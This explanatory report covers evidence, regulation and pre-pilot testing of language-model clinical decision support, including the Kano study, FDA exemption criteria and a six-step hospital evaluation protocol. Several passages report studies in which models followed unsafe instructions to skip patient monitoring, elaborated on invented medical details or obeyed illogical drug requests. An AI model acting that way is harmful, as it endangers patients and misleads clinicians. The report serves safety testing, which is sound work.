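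The fall in use could mean that the advice wasn't worth the time, or that doctors had learned which patients it helped with and stopped asking about the rest. To tell which, a hospital would need to know which patients they still used it for. Use can also rise, as it did with Penda's button during the 2024 review. No clinic used it in more than 54% of visits in July, but seven of the 16 used it in over 60% by September. A vignette experiment can't show use rising or falling over time, because participants use the tool for only an hour or two.

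### Physicians who had examined the same patient

The main evidence that AI Consult improves care comes from physicians reading notes. A study in Kano, Nigeria, gives reason for caution about that method. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues also had a physician examine each patient.

At two clinics, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a plan for each one. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the care, so the model's advice never affected treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. A software error always put the original plan first in the opening weeks, so the ratings below come from about 450 later patients.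 The researchers also tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

The health workers liked the advice. They changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The reviewers disagreed about whether it had:

| Reviewers | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's advice, in points (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
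|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients | 63.4% | −15.8 (−24 to −7) |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | 93.2% | −3.6 (−13 to 6) |
| On-site physicians, all rated patients | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4 to 2) |

The academic physicians, who only read the notes, saw a substantial improvement, while the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, saw little or none. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the model often suggested treating. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

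The comparison is limited because the 59 patients were not typical. The researchers chose them because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different in harm. The intervals for the two groups of reviewers also overlap, so part of the gap could be due to chance. The third row is stronger evidence, and it makes a large benefit unlikely. The improvements at Penda may still be real, since the model's instructions, the software and the clinicians' training all differed. But in Penda's studies no physician examined the same patients, so those studies can't rule out a similar gap.

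The laboratory results were mixed too. After reading the advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money. They added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each was positive. Treatment for the three conditions did not match the test results any better than before.

In one case, the model correctly advised a health worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test, which would have been positive, from the plan and kept the malaria drug. An evaluation of the model alone would have scored its advice as a success.

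Abaluck and colleagues then used GPT-5 to sort the model's recommendations by whether they would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The model had suggested nearly four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest were unclear. Health workers followed about 37% of the changes that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that took it further away, so they were barely able to tell the two apart. However, the physician's plan is a rougher standard than a confirmed diagnosis.

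One possible reason is that the health workers missed or failed to record something important, so the model had incomplete notes. To test this, the researchers kept each health worker's diagnosis and plan, replaced the symptoms and examination findings with the physician's, and ran the model again. Its laboratory test recommendations moved significantly closer to the physician's decisions, but its drug recommendations hardly changed. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Better notes would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes also left out something important.

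## What do regulators require before a system reaches patients?

A company doesn't always need evidence like that from the research studies in Nairobi and Kano before doctors start using its software. In the United States, the requirements depend first on whether the software is a medical device, and much decision support falls outside that definition.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, can require evidence about a device, though not always a clinical trial, before a company sells it. The riskiest devices need the agency's approval. Many others only have to be about as safe and effective as a device already on sale, and the FDA doesn't enforce its rules for some low-risk software. A company doesn't have to give the agency any evidence for software that isn't a device.

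### The US exemption

In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software from the definition of a medical device, but only if it meets four criteria. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies where the agency intends to act.

Under one criterion, exempt software can't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment. It may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. So do hourly pulse and oxygen readings, even if the software takes them from the patient's record.

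The software must also work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, clinical guidelines or published studies. Most text-based tools easily meet this requirement.

To qualify, the software must also support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. Software that makes recommendations to patients doesn't qualify. Software that lists treatment options does, even if it ranks them, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction normally doesn't. When only one option is clinically appropriate, software that gives just that option is still a device, but under the guidance the FDA won't enforce the device rules if the software meets the other criteria. One of the agency's examples is software that gives a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable.

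The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a particular problem with language models, because a model that wrongly rules out a torn aorta will also present a heart attack as the only reasonable diagnosis. The preferred list format isn't obviously safer either, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list of five.

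The last criterion matters most for language models. The software must enable the clinician to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends telling her:

- what the software is for, and for which users and patients
- what information it needs and how to obtain it
- in plain language, how the developer built and tested it, and with what data
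- which facts about this patient matter, and which expected information is missing or unusable

Two of the agency's examples show how strict this can be. Software that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies is exempt if the doctor can read the full studies and see which ones best match her patient, but similar software that ranks depression treatments is a device if it provides neither the full studies nor a way to see which ones best match.

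It is unclear whether a language model can meet this standard. The guidance includes "AI/ML techniques" in a list of methods that a developer might describe, so the FDA doesn't rule AI out, although Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. But a company that builds on another firm's model may not know enough about the model's training data to describe it. The FDA accepts other ways of enabling independent review, but it doesn't say whether cited passages would be enough.

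### One model, two legal positions

The time available for a decision can also determine whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA doesn't accept that clinicians can independently review advice meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because they are unlikely to have time. Its position is based partly on automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations. The FDA defines this bias to include both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

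Suppose a company sells a hospital two functions that use the same language model and patient records. In the first, the woman with chest pain has recovered and returned to a clinic, where her doctor asks the software about long-term treatment. It lists several options, with guideline passages, the facts it took from her record, and a note that it had no letters from other hospitals.

In the second, the software runs in the background of the emergency department. It reads the written report of her heart tracing and a blood test for heart damage, then displays an alert that she may be having a heart attack.

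| What the law asks | Cited answer in the clinic | Unasked alert in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Does it avoid images, signals and patterns? | Yes | Yes, if it uses only the written report and a single blood result |
| Does it work with medical information? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it support the doctor without directing her? | Yes, it offers options | No, it gives a specific diagnosis |
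| Can she review the basis independently? | Probably, if the company explains the model well enough | No, the decision is urgent |
| Likely status | Not a device | Device |

The alert closely matches one of the FDA's examples of a device. Whether the cited answer counts as a device has to be inferred, because none of the agency's examples involves a language model.

Citations alone don't exempt the first function. If the company intended it for use during a suspected heart attack, it would not be exempt either, because the doctor would have too little time to check the answer. The FDA does exempt alerts about drug interactions if they use current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A conventional warning against combining nitroglycerin with sildenafil would therefore probably need no FDA review, even though the doctor might have only seconds to read it. It is less clear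 whether the exemption would cover a warning that a language model wrote after finding the sildenafil in a letter.

Under the law, whether a function is a device also depends on how the company intends it to be used, which may differ from how doctors use it. The clinic function wouldn't become a device just because a doctor opened it during an emergency and followed its answer without reading the citations.

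### What evidence the FDA might ask for

There is little precedent for software that does count as a device. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read have come closer, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Both draft preliminary X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. In 2026 the FDA gave both a Breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but doesn't permit sales.

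In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stresses on the paper's web page that it is not even draft guidance. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

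The paper ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. Software that calculates a risk score would need less scrutiny than software that prescribes a drug. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency is also considering whether risk depends on the user, since a patient may be less able than a clinician to recognise a wrong answer, and a generalist may differ from a specialist. A long conversation can also move gradually from general information to an instruction. The current exemption is poorly suited to such conversations because it requires a company to know in advance which kind of output its software will give.

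No developer can test every question a user might type, so the FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a developer would first run benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. It would then have to confirm that the device works in real or clinically representative conditions.

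That confirmation could come from past patient data, standardised patients, clinicians' judgements of the answers, or a silent trial, in which the software runs on live patient data but the treating clinicians do not see its output. The FDA would ask for a prospective study, which follows new patients, only where the risk warranted it.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This makes some sense for software that changes often. But the monitoring would have to be much better than voluntary reporting, which produced very little feedback in Brussels.

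### Europe, Britain and the World Health Organization

The European Union has no direct equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk levels, and to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation must assess any device in class IIa or above before the company can sell it. The cited answer in the clinic, which is probably exempt in the United States, would probably need this assessment in the EU.

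The EU's AI Act of 2024 builds on this by treating an AI system as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs such an assessment. The developer then has extra duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The oversight section explicitly requires a design that helps users stay aware of automation bias. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, so they don't yet apply to medical devices.

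Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. It said in 2023 that a language model developed or adapted for medical use is likely to be a medical device, and that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims.

The World Health Organization published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which can work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models intended for health care, and require independent audits after large-scale release. The guidance has no legal force, and its recommendations apply only to models with a health purpose.

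### Chatbots with no declared medical purpose

Many clinicians use general-purpose chatbots that nobody has presented to a regulator as medical. The US rules seem to exclude these products, much as the British rules do. The FDA says an activity monitor isn't a medical device if its maker doesn't specifically intend or market it for a medical purpose, even though it measures the body. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot can discuss chest pain without being a device. A chatbot that a company offers specifically to clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, has a clearer medical purpose and would more plausibly rely on the exemption for decision support.

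The law may require no evidence for the chatbot on a doctor's phone, even though that chatbot has the least information about the patient. If a company connects the same model to the patient's record and sells it for diagnosis, it may have to provide evidence. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by claiming less for its product, even if the model's answers stay the same.

The gap is hard to close. If regulators judged products by how people actually use them, every popular chatbot could become a medical device, and so could search engines. The FDA's proposed tests wouldn't help directly because they are for devices. A hospital can decide which chatbots its staff may use for patient care, but it has much less control over what they use on their personal phones.

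Disclaimers don't solve the problem either. The agency is asking whether a patient-facing answer is any less of an instruction when it ends with advice to talk to a doctor. That advice probably offers little protection if the answer has already told someone with a serious asthma attack to wait until tomorrow.

### How much should regulators rely on clinicians?

One argument for light rules is that they give patients earlier access to useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that badly designed rules could delay them and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost of the rules, but delay can harm patients too. In the NOHARM benchmark, doing nothing risked severe harm more often than following the advice of any system tested.

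Light rules also let hospitals replace a model faster. If every change needed a new review, a hospital might have to keep an older model that made more errors. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the January guidance was meant to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The agency issued it without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

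According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the previous guidance, from 2022, said the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote into the law. On this view, Congress chose to trust clinicians who can check the advice, and the agency should respect that choice.

It is reasonable to trust clinicians more than patients. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that a professional may be better placed to question an answer and compare it with other clinical information. Clinicians can also examine the patient. But the exemption requires only that the software enable them to review its advice. The company doesn't have to show that clinicians who can review wrong advice reject it, and the experiments described earlier suggest that they often don't. The FDA says only that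 developers may need to test usability in some cases.

The guidance's distinction between urgent and other decisions covers only part of the problem. It cites a 2004 conference paper for its claim about urgency. In Rosbach and colleagues' more recent experiment, a countdown did not change how many correct answers the pathologists abandoned. More time to check is useful, but it doesn't ensure that a doctor will find the error.

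She also cannot review information the software never received. The FDA recommends a warning about missing information, but this works only for information the software is set up to expect, such as a blood result that hasn't arrived, so it would probably not cover the lung clinic's letter.

Light rules therefore seem easiest to defend for reference tools and conventional drug warnings, where a doctor can check a specific claim against a source. They are harder to defend when a model interprets an individual patient's record and the main protection is that somebody could notice a mistake. Regulators could ask for evidence that people do notice such mistakes, and this wouldn't require a large patient trial. Chanda and colleagues' experiment with citations is a possible template. A regulator would need an experiment with more cases of wrong advice, but it would still be much smaller than the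 trial in Kenya.

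## What should be tested before a clinical pilot?

A hospital doesn't need to wait for a regulator to ask before testing whether its own doctors notice a model's mistakes. This test is the fourth of the six steps below, because cheaper tests can rule out a bad system first. The steps begin with paperwork, then move to old records, prepared cases with doctors, and finally live patients.

A hypothetical emergency department with 36,000 consultations a year wants to pilot an assistant that compares a doctor's plan with the patient's record. When the doctor clicks a button, the software sends the model the record, the plan and a fixed question.

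### Step 1: define the use and freeze the system

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends first specifying who will receive the output, when the software will run, what information it will have, what action will follow and how staff will manage errors. In the example, a doctor treating an adult asks the assistant for a review after writing her plan and before placing any orders. Nobody uses the assistant for children or to assign urgency. "Supporting clinicians" would be too vague a purpose to determine which cases belong in the test.

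How much testing is reasonable also depends on how the model is used. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses into three tiers by how badly an error could hurt a patient, whether staff could reverse the decision, and how much judgement a clinician needs to use the output safely. Drafting a discharge summary is in the lowest tier, summarising a complex patient for a ward round is in the middle, and drug dosing and triage are in the highest. The framework restricts the highest tier to research and closely governed pilots.

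The six authors developed the tiers through discussion and present them as proposals, not validated categories. The lowest tier looks too relaxed in assuming that staff will readily detect errors, since clinicians in the children's emergency department trial missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

The hospital then records the whole configuration and keeps it unchanged until testing ends:

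- the exact model version and its settings
- the hidden instructions that accompany every question
- the documents the software can search, and the limit on how many it passes to the model
- the screen, including any citations, colours and confidence figures

The hidden instructions belong on this list because one sentence can change a model's behaviour considerably. In a September 2026 study in *Communications Medicine*, Mount Sinai researchers gave 20 models instructions that conflicted with patient safety. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, one instruction was to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload, and some versions presented it as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The model had to choose one of four actions, including obeying, keeping the recommended monitoring and asking a clinician for help.

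Without a safety reminder, 16.6% of the choices were potentially harmful. Adding one of three short reminders lowered this to 10.1%. A hospital that tested a model with a reminder but then ran it without one could therefore have a much less safe system than its test results suggested. The reminders didn't help one of the 20 models, so a hospital can't assume that a reminder will help the model it is buying.

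The percentages don't predict the rate of harm in a clinic, because the researchers built the cases around unsafe instructions and listed the harmful action among the options. Market Business News reports that 501 of the 601 cases were variants of only 50 templates. The other 100 came from a database of hospital records.

Writing everything down can reveal differences between the system the company tested and the one the hospital will run, but not whether either gives good advice. The hospital should stop at this step if the company can change the model without telling the hospital, because any later test results might not apply to the changed model.

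### Step 2: test the system on local records

Old records from the hospital make good test cases because they contain the copied notes, local abbreviations and gaps that vignettes usually lack. The model has to receive each record as it stood when the doctor would have asked for its advice. If the test includes the discharge letter, the model can read the final diagnosis there.

The hospital needs a random sample of ordinary consultations to estimate how often the system fails. It also needs a set of difficult cases, because a random sample may contain no patient like the woman with the sildenafil. It should keep the two sets of results separate, since the failure rate on difficult cases is a poor estimate of the rate in an ordinary week.

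Physicians should decide what counts as an acceptable answer before they see any of the model's answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, show how to do this for cases without a single right answer. Twenty senior physicians from six disciplines wrote six rules for each of 40 cases, without seeing what the software or other doctors had proposed. Of the 240 rules, 101 described actions that were acceptable only under certain conditions. Allowing conditional answers would have avoided some of the problems in the triage dispute, where judges had to assign conditional advice to one of four letters.

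The difficult set should include cases with missing information. Testers could take the record of a patient on sildenafil, remove the only letter that mentions the drug, and see whether the model prompts the user about other medicines before it endorses nitroglycerin. If the software allows follow-up questions, testers can answer them with scripted replies, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues proposed for triage.

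Some questions should also rest on a false premise. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes an earlier Mount Sinai study with 300 queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A one-line caution helped. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, but the test is easy enough to repeat on a new system.

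A false premise can also sound ordinary. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* gives an example of the illogical drug requests that models tend to obey. The request is for a note telling people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead. The models had already correctly identified the two names as the same drug.

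In other cases, the right answer is to do nothing. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), a Russian press report, describes a study by Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the Israeli health organisation Clalit that paired such cases with similar ones in which the patient needed the test. A young man whose back hurts after he lifted furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman who has had breast cancer and has new back pain at night may well need one. Without cases like hers, a model could get a perfect score by advising against every scan.

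Six models answered 225 scenarios three times each. They recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases, mostly thyroid ultrasounds and electrocardiograms, and withheld necessary care in 0.6%. In the same disputed situations, one model recommended an unneeded test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time.

Part of that difference may reflect a real disagreement in medicine, because two American professional bodies give different advice about small thyroid nodules. A hospital should choose which guideline it follows before it scores the answers, or it may reject a model for following the other one.

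Hospitals that use more than one language have to repeat these tests in each language. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, the safety problems differed by language. The English answers included services that didn't fit the local context, while the Traditional Chinese answers recommended unverified additional treatments.

Old records can't show what would have happened to a patient who received the model's advice. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's antibiotic choices with clinicians' for 493 past admissions. The model's choices agreed more often with a set of prescribing rules, but the paper warns against reading this as evidence of safety or clinical superiority.

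Some faults should stop the project before the pilot, regardless of the average score. If letters from other hospitals often fail to reach the model, the hospital should fix the connection and repeat the test. It should also stop the project if the model recommends a dangerous treatment because of a detail the testers invented.

### Step 3: count severe errors and repeat the questions

A single quality score can hide dangerous advice, as Agweyu and colleagues found with AI Consult. Reviewers should therefore record whether each answer contains a severe error and whether it omits an essential action before rating its overall quality. To count omissions, they need the list of essential actions from step 2, because a fluent answer can leave out a scan without any sign that it is missing.

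At least two physicians should grade each answer independently. Raters in *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* agreed poorly on what counted as a hallucination. Physicians may agree more easily on what could happen to the patient if a doctor followed the advice, though the reviewers in Kenya often disagreed about treatment errors too. A second language model can sort the answers first, but physicians need to check a sample of those it passes as well as those it flags.

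If the screen will show a confidence figure, the hospital should check its calibration on the same cases and count the severely wrong answers shown with high confidence.

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that a model selects its text partly at random, so the hospital also has to ask the same question more than once. In the safety-reminder study, the researchers ran each combination ten times. All ten answers fell in the same category in 80.4% of these groups, but some of the other groups included both safe and potentially harmful choices. Even a consistent group may not be safe, because a model can make the same harmful choice ten times.

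If a model gives dangerous advice about a particular patient one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The chance falls to 35% with ten runs and about 4% with thirty. Physicians can't grade 30 answers to every case, so most repeat runs should be on cases where an error could kill someone.

When each case is run several times, one randomly chosen run per case is enough to estimate how often a doctor will get a severe error. In the set of dangerous cases, however, a severe error in any run deserves investigation.

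The button in the example always sends the same question, but many systems let doctors type their own. To test those systems, several doctors should each write a question about the same patient, including one doctor who already favours the wrong diagnosis. Tests should vary the output format only in ways that could occur in practice. Reordering lettered options is a useful test for software that returns a category, but it is irrelevant to an assistant that writes prose.

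### How many cases without an error are enough?

The reviewers may find no severe errors at all, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no severe error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the statistical rule of three, if 300 cases produce no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate is 3/300, or 1%. At any higher rate, 300 cases without a severe error would happen less than 5% of the time. A rate of 1% would mean about 360 severe errors in the department's 36,000 consultations.

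| Independent cases with no severe error | Upper limit on the rate | Severe errors at that rate in 36,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3,600 |
| 300 | about 1% | 360 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 108 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 36 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 4 |

These are upper limits, so the true number could be far lower. But small tests leave wide uncertainty. In *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*, three models handled all ten test cases correctly, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy ran from about 72% to 100%.

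To establish that a system's severe error rate is below 0.1%, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a severe error. If one severe error occurs, it needs about 4,740 cases, and if two occur, about 6,300. Good systems can easily fail such a test. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 3,000 cases without a severe error only 22% of the time.

A hospital might accept a severe error rate of up to 1% and plan to extend the test from 300 cases to about 475 if it finds exactly one severe error. This is reasonable, but the hospital has to account for the second chance this gives the system to pass. A system with a true severe error rate of 1% would pass the original test about 5% of the time and the extendable one about 7.5% of the time. Adding cases without a plan until the result looks acceptable would be much worse.

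The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the hospital's patients. Thirty patients with ten variants or ten runs each don't count as 300 independent cases. The original emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study had this problem. Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of severe ones, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the severe error rate at about 1.25%, or 450 severe errors a year.

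The error rate a hospital should accept depends on how often doctors make the same errors without the software and how many of the software's errors they would catch. The hospital should set its limit before the reviewers see any answers, and stop the project or change the system if the measured rate exceeds it.

### Step 4: plant errors in a reader study

The hospital gives some doctors prepared cases in which part of the software's advice is wrong, to learn how many errors doctors would catch. The participants should be the people who will use the software, including night staff and those who dislike it, and they should see the same screen as in the pilot.

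Step 3 is probably the best source of errors to plant, because errors the system actually made should be about as hard to notice as those in the pilot. Some of the advice should leave out an essential action, because omissions were the most common severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

If doctors answer each case before and after seeing the advice, the hospital can measure how often they accept needed corrections (RAIR) and how often they keep right answers (RSR). But doctors may see the assistant differently when they have to answer first. If the pilot won't require a first answer, some participants should see the advice immediately. The hospital can then compare their decisions on cases with sound and flawed advice, although it won't know which doctors changed their minds.

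In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), the preprint on neurological intensive care described earlier, each physician used the same model under both helpful and harmful instructions, so differences in skill between physicians don't distort the comparison.

The precision of an RSR estimate depends more on the number of wrong answers in the test than on the total number of cases. Suppose 40 doctors each review 20 cases, five of which contain a planted error, so that they make 200 decisions with wrong advice. If the doctors would have been right alone in 70% of those decisions, the hospital can calculate RSR from 140 of them. With an RSR of 50%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way if the decisions were independent.

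If 40 doctors each see five errors, the 200 results aren't independent, because each doctor contributes several. The margin of error is therefore wider than it would be for 200 independent results. It would be wider still if all 40 doctors saw the same five errors, since one unusually tempting error would affect a fifth of the results. It would be better to prepare 20 different errors and give each doctor five of them.

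Wang and colleagues ran a much larger reader study, with 250 physicians at 98 institutions. Each physician planned treatment for nine patients with lung cancer: three without help, three with a search tool and three with the assistant. The search tool and the assistant drew on the same knowledge base. On a 100-point scale of how fully the plans met the experts' requirements, the adjusted averages were 53.4 without help, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with the assistant.

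In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the assistant raised scores by about 13 points compared with no help but only about five compared with the search tool. A hospital whose doctors already have a good reference source should include it in the comparison, or it will overestimate how much the assistant adds. The score measures the content of the plans rather than their safety for patients. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the assistant. The researchers also didn't plant wrong advice, so even this large experiment can't show how often physicians would reject it.

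The hospital should combine this result with the error rate from step 3. If severe errors could occur in as many as 360 consultations a year and doctors in the reader study follow half of them, up to 180 a year could reach a patient's plan. Some of those doctors would have made the same mistake alone, so the software wouldn't be responsible for all 180. The hospital should stop if the total exceeds its limit, or if doctors with the assistant make more severe errors than those without it after the results are adjusted to reflect a realistic share of wrong advice.

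After the experiment, the organisers have to tell every participant which advice was wrong. Otherwise a doctor might remember a planted error as medical knowledge.

A reader study is too short to show whether doctors stop checking the model's advice after six months of good advice. Doctors in the study may also be unusually careful because they know they are being watched. The prepared cases also have all their information on the screen from the start, which isn't true of live patients.

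### Step 5: run the system silently on live patients

New patients may differ from those in the old records, and a silent trial can reveal this while the advice stays hidden from the treating clinicians. *The silent trial* describes an older type of AI that detected blocked kidneys in infants. Before the silent trial, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.50 on new patients.

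The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Testing on additional patients matters because a correction may work only on the cases that revealed the problem.

A language model that reads notes would have different problems, but its input can also change. A laboratory may rename a test, or a software update may stop letters from other hospitals from arriving. A silent trial at full volume can also show that the model produces too many alerts or responds too slowly, a problem Penda Health discovered only after launch.

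Silent trials can be fairly large. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one that covered 1,052 admissions over six months at a children's hospital. The software predicted length of stay, and the researchers could later check each prediction against the actual stay. Advice about treatment is harder to check because somebody has to judge its quality.

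The emergency department in the example sees about 3,000 patients a month, which is the number the 0.1% limit requires. The software could review all of that month's plans at little cost, but having two physicians spend ten minutes each on every answer would take 1,000 hours in total. Most hospitals would have to check a random sample of the answers and accept a weaker limit.

A random sample may also underestimate the error rate in the pilot, since doctors will probably click the button more often for complicated cases. Reviewers should look at these cases separately to see whether the system does worse on them.

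A chatbot's output is hard to hide from doctors because they have to type a question to get an answer. *AI is already in the theatre of war* describes PEACH, a chatbot for care around surgery that was tested in a way that partly solves this problem. In 240 real cases, clinicians made their decisions first and then compared the chatbot's answers with guidelines and expert opinion. This order keeps the chatbot from influencing the original decision, though the trial is not strictly silent because clinicians still see the answers.

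The hospital must also decide what to do when a hidden answer correctly identifies an emergency. If reviewers read the answers weeks later, they may find a warning that could have saved a patient. A physician outside the treating team could review the most serious warnings within minutes and call the team if necessary. This makes the trial slightly less realistic, but leaving such a warning unread seems hard to justify.

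*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that a US research ethics board must assess whether the software is a medical device even when nobody acts on its output. The guide also requires researchers to document stress tests with unusual inputs before live use.

A silent trial can't measure what doctors do with the advice. The hospital should not start the pilot if severe errors are clearly more frequent than on the old records, if essential documents go missing, or if staff would get more warnings than they could reasonably read. It should fix the fault and repeat the silent trial on new patients.

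### Step 6: monitor the pilot and retest after updates

Before the pilot starts, the hospital should name someone who can switch the system off without convening a committee, and decide what would trigger a shutdown. One trigger could be a serious injury or near miss that reviewers trace to the system's advice. Another could be a fault in the record of what the model received, because reviewers need that record to investigate any other problem.

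Voluntary reports aren't enough, as the Brussels hospital found. Reviewing a random sample of consultations is better, but it takes time to reveal a problem. If reviewers check 50 consultations a week and the severe error rate is 1%, they will find no severe errors in about 61% of weeks. If the rate doubles to 2%, they will still find none in about 36% of weeks. The stopping rule should therefore use a running total of severe errors over a couple of months as well as single events.

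Reviewers can find problems faster if they also read the cases most likely to contain them, such as those in which a doctor changed her plan after getting the model's advice or the patient came back within three days. These cases may show which kind of advice is causing harm, but they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

The frozen configuration will eventually change. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai researchers raise safety concerns about ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the triage study called for continuing independent evaluation because companies often update such systems. According to UA.News, the safety-reminder researchers propose that hospitals automate their safety tests and repeat them after model updates.

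A reasonable rule is to rerun the difficult cases after every change, even a one-line change to the hidden instructions. A new model version would also need a fresh random sample and a short silent run while the old version stays in use. The hospital would repeat the reader study if the screen changed or the new model made a different kind of error. It should withhold some test cases from the company, which could otherwise adjust the product until it passed them.

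An update can be risky even if the overall error rate stays the same. If the old model made three severe errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes three different ones, doctors who learned to watch for the old errors may miss the new ones.

### Reporting guidelines and pass marks

A company may tell a hospital that its evidence follows DECIDE-AI or TRIPOD-LLM, which are guidelines for reporting studies. Neither specifies how accurate or safe a system must be, so a paper could fully follow either one and still report that the system harmed many patients.

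DECIDE-AI applies to the first live evaluation of decision support, which here is the pilot. It focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, how people use the system, and preparation for larger trials. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped develop DECIDE-AI.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would apply to any study. For one item, researchers describe the medical problem, current practice, the patients, the users and how the system fits into the users' work. A hospital that has completed step 1 will already have this description.

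TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate a language model, so it is more relevant to steps 2 and 3. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used it to assess 23 published studies. Most explained their background and aims adequately, but many left out details of the model and prompts, and few considered how a hospital would use the system.

*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found a similar problem in eight studies, none of which reported its prompts in full. A hospital that can't tell which instructions produced a published result can't know whether its own system is the same. Following TRIPOD-LLM would help with this, though it doesn't make a system safer.

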